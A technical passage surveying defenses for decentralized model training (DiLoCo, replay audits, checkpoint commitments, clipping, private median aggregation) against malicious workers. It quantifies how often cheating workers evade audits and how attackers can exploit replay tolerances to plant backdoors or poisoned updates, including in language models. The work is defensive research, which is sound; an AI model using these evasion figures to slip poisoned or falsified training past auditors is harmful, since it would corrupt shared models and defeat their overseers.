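Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, designed a system for volunteers who train a model together with no trusted server. It uses data-parallel training (H = 1) on a public dataset. A public random seed fixes which examples each worker must use, so anyone with the current weights can recompute anyone else's gradient. A step runs as follows:

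1. Every worker computes its gradient and broadcasts a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and publishing it commits the worker to that exact gradient.
2. The workers combine their gradients with centered clipping.
3. Together they generate a random number that no worker can predict or control. It picks a few validators and assigns each of them a worker to check.
4. Each validator recomputes that worker's gradient instead of computing its own for the next step.
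5. If a validator reports a mismatch, all the workers recompute the disputed gradient. They ban the checked worker if the report is right, and the validator if it is false.

Clipping limits the harm an attacker can do in one step, and the random checks limit how many steps the attacker gets. Gorbunov and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with 16 workers, seven of them malicious. With two validators per step, which took an eighth of the computation, the model quickly regained its earlier accuracy after every attack. The workers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. Newcomers must compute correct gradients for some time before their work counts, so joining under many names gives an attacker no more influence than its computing power allows.

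### Redoing a whole round

In DiLoCo, the auditor has to redo H local steps instead of recomputing one gradient, starting from the worker's private AdamW averages. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, where a replay also needs the state of the random number generator and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data. If each DiLoCo worker sends a hash of its averages with every update, the auditor can confirm that a round started from the averages the previous one ended with, but not that the worker computed the earlier round honestly.

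Suppose auditors check a random 1 percent of submissions, and a check always exposes a false one. A worker that cheats every time then makes an average of 99 undetected submissions before an auditor catches it. In data-parallel training, where workers submit after every step, those submissions cover 99 steps. With H = 500 local steps per submission, they cover 49,500 steps, or 77 percent of a 128-round run like DiLoCo's main experiment. The worker has about a 28 percent chance (0.99^128) of finishing that run undetected. With H = 1, the same run has 64,000 submissions, and the chance is practically zero.

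The audits use 1 percent of the training computation at both H = 1 and H = 500, because each check at H = 500 takes 500 times as much computation but there are 1/500 as many checks. To have a 95 percent chance of catching the cheater within ten rounds at H = 500, auditors would have to redo about 26 percent of all submissions. At H = 1, they would have the same chance over the same 5,000 steps by checking 0.06 percent.

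An attacker that needs only one round escapes detection 99 times out of 100 at either setting, but that round contains far more training at H = 500. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, rejected random checks for a related reason. They studied training that splits the model between machines, where some attacks do their damage within a few steps, before a random check is likely to find them. Having two workers do every job would avoid this problem but would reduce how much training the group can do.

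Longer rounds also delay the result of an audit. An auditor as fast as the worker takes a full round to repeat the worker's computation, and outer momentum keeps applying the suspect update in the meantime. If all eight workers then had to redo the disputed work, as Gorbunov and colleagues' procedure requires, the group would lose another round.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, describe a way to settle a dispute that takes less computation. The trainer and the auditor both hash their state at regular points. They compare the hashes at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With a hash for each of 500 steps, about nine comparisons locate the step where the hashes first differ, and a judge redoes only that step. The auditor must still do the full replay that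 starts the dispute.

### Commitments inside a round

An auditor can avoid replaying the whole round if the worker also commits to intermediate checkpoints. The worker saves its complete state at regular intervals, for example every 50 steps, and sends hashes of these states with its update. A random draw after that determines which segments the worker has to open. The auditor loads the state at the start of a segment, redoes the 50 steps and compares the result with the committed state at the end.

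Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, worked out how likely such checks are to succeed. If a share s of the segments is false and the auditor checks k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is at least

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

If a tenth of the segments are false, checking 29 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false segment. The next table assumes H = 500 and an auditor who can redo 1 percent of all steps.

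| Segment length | Segments checked per worker | Chance of detection per round if every segment is false | Chance if one segment is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 1 every 100 rounds | 1% | 1% |
| 50 steps | 1 every 10 rounds | 10% | 1% |
| 5 steps | 1 every round | 100% | 1% |

Short segments quickly expose a worker that does no training. They don't help against a worker that trains honestly for most of the round and falsifies a single segment, which can be enough to produce a malicious update. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of planting a backdoor, and put the chance of catching one altered segment in their own runs at 1.5 to 12 percent. Commitments are therefore better at stopping workers who want to be paid for work they skipped than at stopping saboteurs.

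Nguyen and colleagues point out that the segments must also join up. Otherwise, a worker could commit to segments from one run and submit a model from another. In DiLoCo, the first segment must begin at the shared weights, each later one must begin where the previous one ended, and the last must end at the weights that produced the update.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve the chance of catching altered steps by checking suspicious ones more often. Their auditor ranks steps by how much the reported loss changed and how far the weights moved, then draws most of its checks from the top 15 percent. They set the number of checks to give at least a 90 percent chance of selecting an altered step. When the trainer had quadrupled the learning rate at some steps, the ranking cut the audit time by 49 or 67 percent compared with uniform random checks. When the trainer had skipped updates instead,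 none of the altered steps ranked high, and the audit took 38 percent longer. The trainer also reports the loss and weight changes used for the ranking, so it could smooth them.

### The cost of keeping checkpoints

An AdamW checkpoint stores each weight and two running averages for it. At four bytes per number, that is 1.8 gigabytes for a model with 150 million weights and 120 gigabytes for one with 10 billion. With H = 500 and a checkpoint every 50 steps, a worker training the larger model would store about 1.2 terabytes per round. It can delete most of this once the auditor has drawn its segments. Nguyen and colleagues used a similar schedule, keeping one pass over the data at a time, and needed 5 to 17 times less storage than keeping every checkpoint would have required.

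In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, each worker already saves its weights and inner optimizer state regularly so that training can resume after a failure. Adding hashes to those files would turn them into commitments, but the saves may be too far apart for short audits.

Very short segments, though, add a lot of computation. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) estimated the total computation for a million-step fine-tuning run in which five auditors each check 5 percent of the segments. Checking raised the total by 29 percent with 100-step segments and by 14 percent with 2,000-step segments. With one-step segments, the total was more than 16 times that of unchecked training, because there were so many states to hash, load and authenticate.

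### When an honest replay doesn't match

Computers round nearly every calculation, so the order in which a chip adds numbers affects the last digits, and different graphics processors use different orders. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same model on three types of graphics processor with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings, and still got different weights. Each step starts from the previous step's result, so small differences can grow over a round. A hash comparison then fails even if the worker was honest.

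One solution is to make the replay exact. Xia and colleagues required matching hardware and software, and reproduced all 2,100 steps they tested bit for bit, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. For the 7-billion-weight model, the deterministic calculations and record-keeping made training 13 to 50 percent slower. They fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, so their checkpoints were much smaller than DiLoCo's would be.

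Srivastava and colleagues dealt with rounding differences between processors by calculating at higher precision and recording which way the trainer rounded, so that the auditor could round the same way. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of every calculation. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 data-center processors, and anyone can replay any step on an ordinary computer. They hashed the state after every step and saved a full checkpoint every 100 steps. Training was about five times slower than with optimized software. Hashing took about 6 of the 28 seconds per step, and they expect to eliminate nearly all of that time.

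The other solution is to tolerate some difference between the replayed and committed weights, but an attacker can exploit that tolerance. For one image model, Nguyen and colleagues sometimes had to accept a difference as large as 84 percent of the model's total movement during the segment. Su and colleagues measured how the opportunity for attack grows with segment length. They simulated a trainer that pushes the model toward chosen wrong answers as hard as it can while still passing the check. The table shows how often this trainer succeeded when the auditor measured the distance between the replayed and committed final weights.

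| Steps per segment | BERT-large (text classifier) | Qwen3-4B (language model) | ResNet-152 (image classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

An auditor who can't replay exactly therefore has a second reason to prefer short segments. Su and colleagues did much better by comparing gradients. Their auditor computes the gradient at both sets of final weights on the same batch, then checks whether each number's difference stays within the range seen in honest replays on ten types of processor. No attack in this test succeeded at any segment length. The method has not yet been tested under DiLoCo's conditions, since the language-model tests trained only part of the model and excluded attacks on the optimizer's own state, which a DiLoCo worker carries from round to round.

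### Data that the worker chose

A replay shows that a worker computed its reported result from its reported data. If the worker chose poisoned text and trained on it correctly, the replay will still match. Xia and colleagues state that this case is out of scope.

Recomputation catches poisoned data only if something other than the worker determines which data the worker uses. In Gorbunov and colleagues' system, the public seed assigns the data. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the auditor reran each segment on the agreed dataset and rejected every run with altered labels. Donaghy and colleagues derive the entire order of their training text from a seed, so the order is the same for any number of machines. They note that an audit can reveal undisclosed data but can't remove biases from declared data.

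DiLoCo could work the same way if the organizer gave each worker a numbered share of a common dataset and fixed the order of the batches. It can't if partners join because they have private text that they won't show to an auditor, and for them recomputation checks only the arithmetic.

### Testing updates on held-out text

The server can also apply an update to a copy of the shared model and measure the loss on text that no worker trained on. This test needs neither the worker's data nor its AdamW state. It can catch broken hardware, random noise, updates that point against honest training, and workers that send almost no change.

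Longer rounds make this test more practical. A single step barely changes the loss, so a bad step is hard to tell from an ordinary one, but 500 honest steps should produce a clearer improvement, at least early in training. Longer rounds also reduce the computation spent on testing relative to training. Measuring the loss on a batch takes roughly a third of the computation of training on it, so a test on 60 batches takes about as much as 20 training steps. That is 20 times the computation used to produce an update at H = 1, but 4 percent of that used at H = 500.

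The test set has to cover every kind of text the workers use. Otherwise the server may reject an honest worker whose specialty is missing from it.

A backdoor can pass a test on ordinary text because the text doesn't contain its trigger. In a related example from Su and colleagues, a trainer changed a model's answers to ten chosen inputs. All ten changes succeeded on both models tested, but the image classifier's accuracy fell only from 93.14 to 93.06 percent, and the language model's next-token accuracy rose by 0.02 percentage points. Differences this small are easy to mistake for normal variation. The filter that Biswas and colleagues tested in fine-tuning did stop most backdoors, so such tests can help, but a good score on ordinary text isn't evidence that there is no backdoor.

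### Length limits and audits together

Gorbunov and colleagues combine clipping with audits to prove that attackers can deviate only a finite number of times on average and that each deviation has a limited effect.

The same reasoning gives an estimate for DiLoCo. Suppose the server clips updates to the length of a typical honest one, auditors check 1 percent of submissions in full, and one of eight workers cheats every time. At H = 1, the cheating worker sends an average of 99 malicious updates before an audit catches it, and can move the model by about 12 times the length of an honest one-step update. In a 128-round run at H = 500, the average falls to about 72 because the run may end before the worker is caught. Those updates can move the model by about 9 times the length of an honest 500-step update.

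How much worse that is depends on how honest updates grow with H. If their steps are mostly noise, a 500-step update is about 22 times as long as a one-step update, and the attacker can move the model about 16 times as far as at H = 1. If the steps all point the same way, those figures rise to 500 and about 360. They leave out outer momentum, which at DiLoCo's settings would multiply the effect by up to seven. A larger H is worse for the defender here because the attacker can move the model farther in each round, while the number of rounds before detection hardly changes.

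### Private aggregation hides the evidence

Federated learning often adds a protection that interferes with all these checks. Because an update can reveal something about the data behind it, workers encrypt or mask their updates so that the server learns only the total. The server then can't test or compare individual updates, and it can't clip them without further cryptography. An auditor can't recompute the work either without seeing the data that the worker wants to protect.

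Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), in *GISKARD*, describe this conflict and try to have both privacy and robustness. Their system finds an approximate median for each weight without showing anyone the individual values:

1. The system announces a trial value.
2. Each worker compares its own value with it and answers with one bit. It splits the bit into secret shares and sends them to a small committee of other workers.
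3. The committees check that each answer really is 0 or 1, then add up the answers without seeing them.
4. A final committee adds a little noise and reveals only the count. If the count is more than half, the next trial value is lower, and otherwise it is higher.

A malicious worker can change each count by at most one, however extreme its update. The full system tolerates malicious workers as long as they make up less than a quarter of all workers.

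Touat and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 workers, a tenth of them malicious, a single worker might have to exchange 392 gigabytes to find the median of one number, and this traffic grows in proportion to the number of weights. The system's advantage over its competitors is that traffic per worker grows slowly as more workers join, which matters when training on a million phones but not on eight clusters.

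Robustness also falls when workers have different data. In tests without the encryption where 25 of 100 workers were malicious, a classifier of small photographs reached 57 percent accuracy under one attack when the workers' data was nearly identical, but only 21 percent when it differed moderately. The median is the only remaining defense because no one can examine the separate updates.

A larger H makes private aggregation easier. With H = 500, workers need 128 private medians per weight instead of 64,000. They also need less noise for a given level of privacy. The variance of the noise is proportional to the number of counts the system reveals, so with 500 times fewer rounds, its standard deviation is about 22 times smaller. But clusters that train on public text have little reason to hide their updates and can keep the other checks.

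### Shorter rounds as a defense

The defender can also reduce H. *Prime Collective Communications Library* (2025) describes H as a continuous setting, ranging from something close to data-parallel training to rare communication. The next table shows how the choice of H affects a run of 64,000 steps per worker in which auditors redo 1 percent of submissions in full and one worker always cheats.

| H | Submissions | Average steps before detection in a long run | Chance of escaping for the whole run | Traffic compared with H = 500 |
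|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64,000 | 99 | practically 0 | 500× |
| 50 | 1,280 | 4,950 | under 0.001% | 10× |
| 100 | 640 | 9,900 | 0.2% | 5× |
| 500 | 128 | 49,500 | 28% | 1× |
| 1,000 | 64 | 99,000 | 53% | 0.5× |

Most of the benefit of lowering H comes well before H = 1. Lowering it from 500 to 100 almost eliminates the chance of escaping detection for the whole run, but multiplies traffic by five. Streaming DiLoCo's 4-bit messages would offset most of that increase. Model quality shouldn't suffer, since Douillard and colleagues found slightly better perplexity at H = 50 than at H = 500.

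Commitments every 50 steps make audits at H = 500 as short as those at H = 50 without the extra traffic, but they don't fully replace shorter rounds. A worker that falsifies one segment can still submit an update as long as the limit for a 500-step round allows, while at H = 50 that limit would be between a tenth and a third as large. Shorter rounds also let the server test and reject 50 steps of work at a time, so it loses less when it rejects an honest update by mistake. But they require ten times as many held-out tests for the same number of training steps, and rules that compare workers lose some of the noise averaging that long rounds provide.

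Bandwidth limits how short the rounds can be. For INTELLECT-1, halving H from 100 to 50 local steps would have raised the share of time spent synchronizing from 16 to 27 percent. A run could use short rounds only while a new participant builds up a record of passed audits, then lengthen them, much as Gorbunov and colleagues make newcomers prove themselves before their gradients count. A patient attacker could behave well until the rounds get longer, so the audits would have to continue after that.
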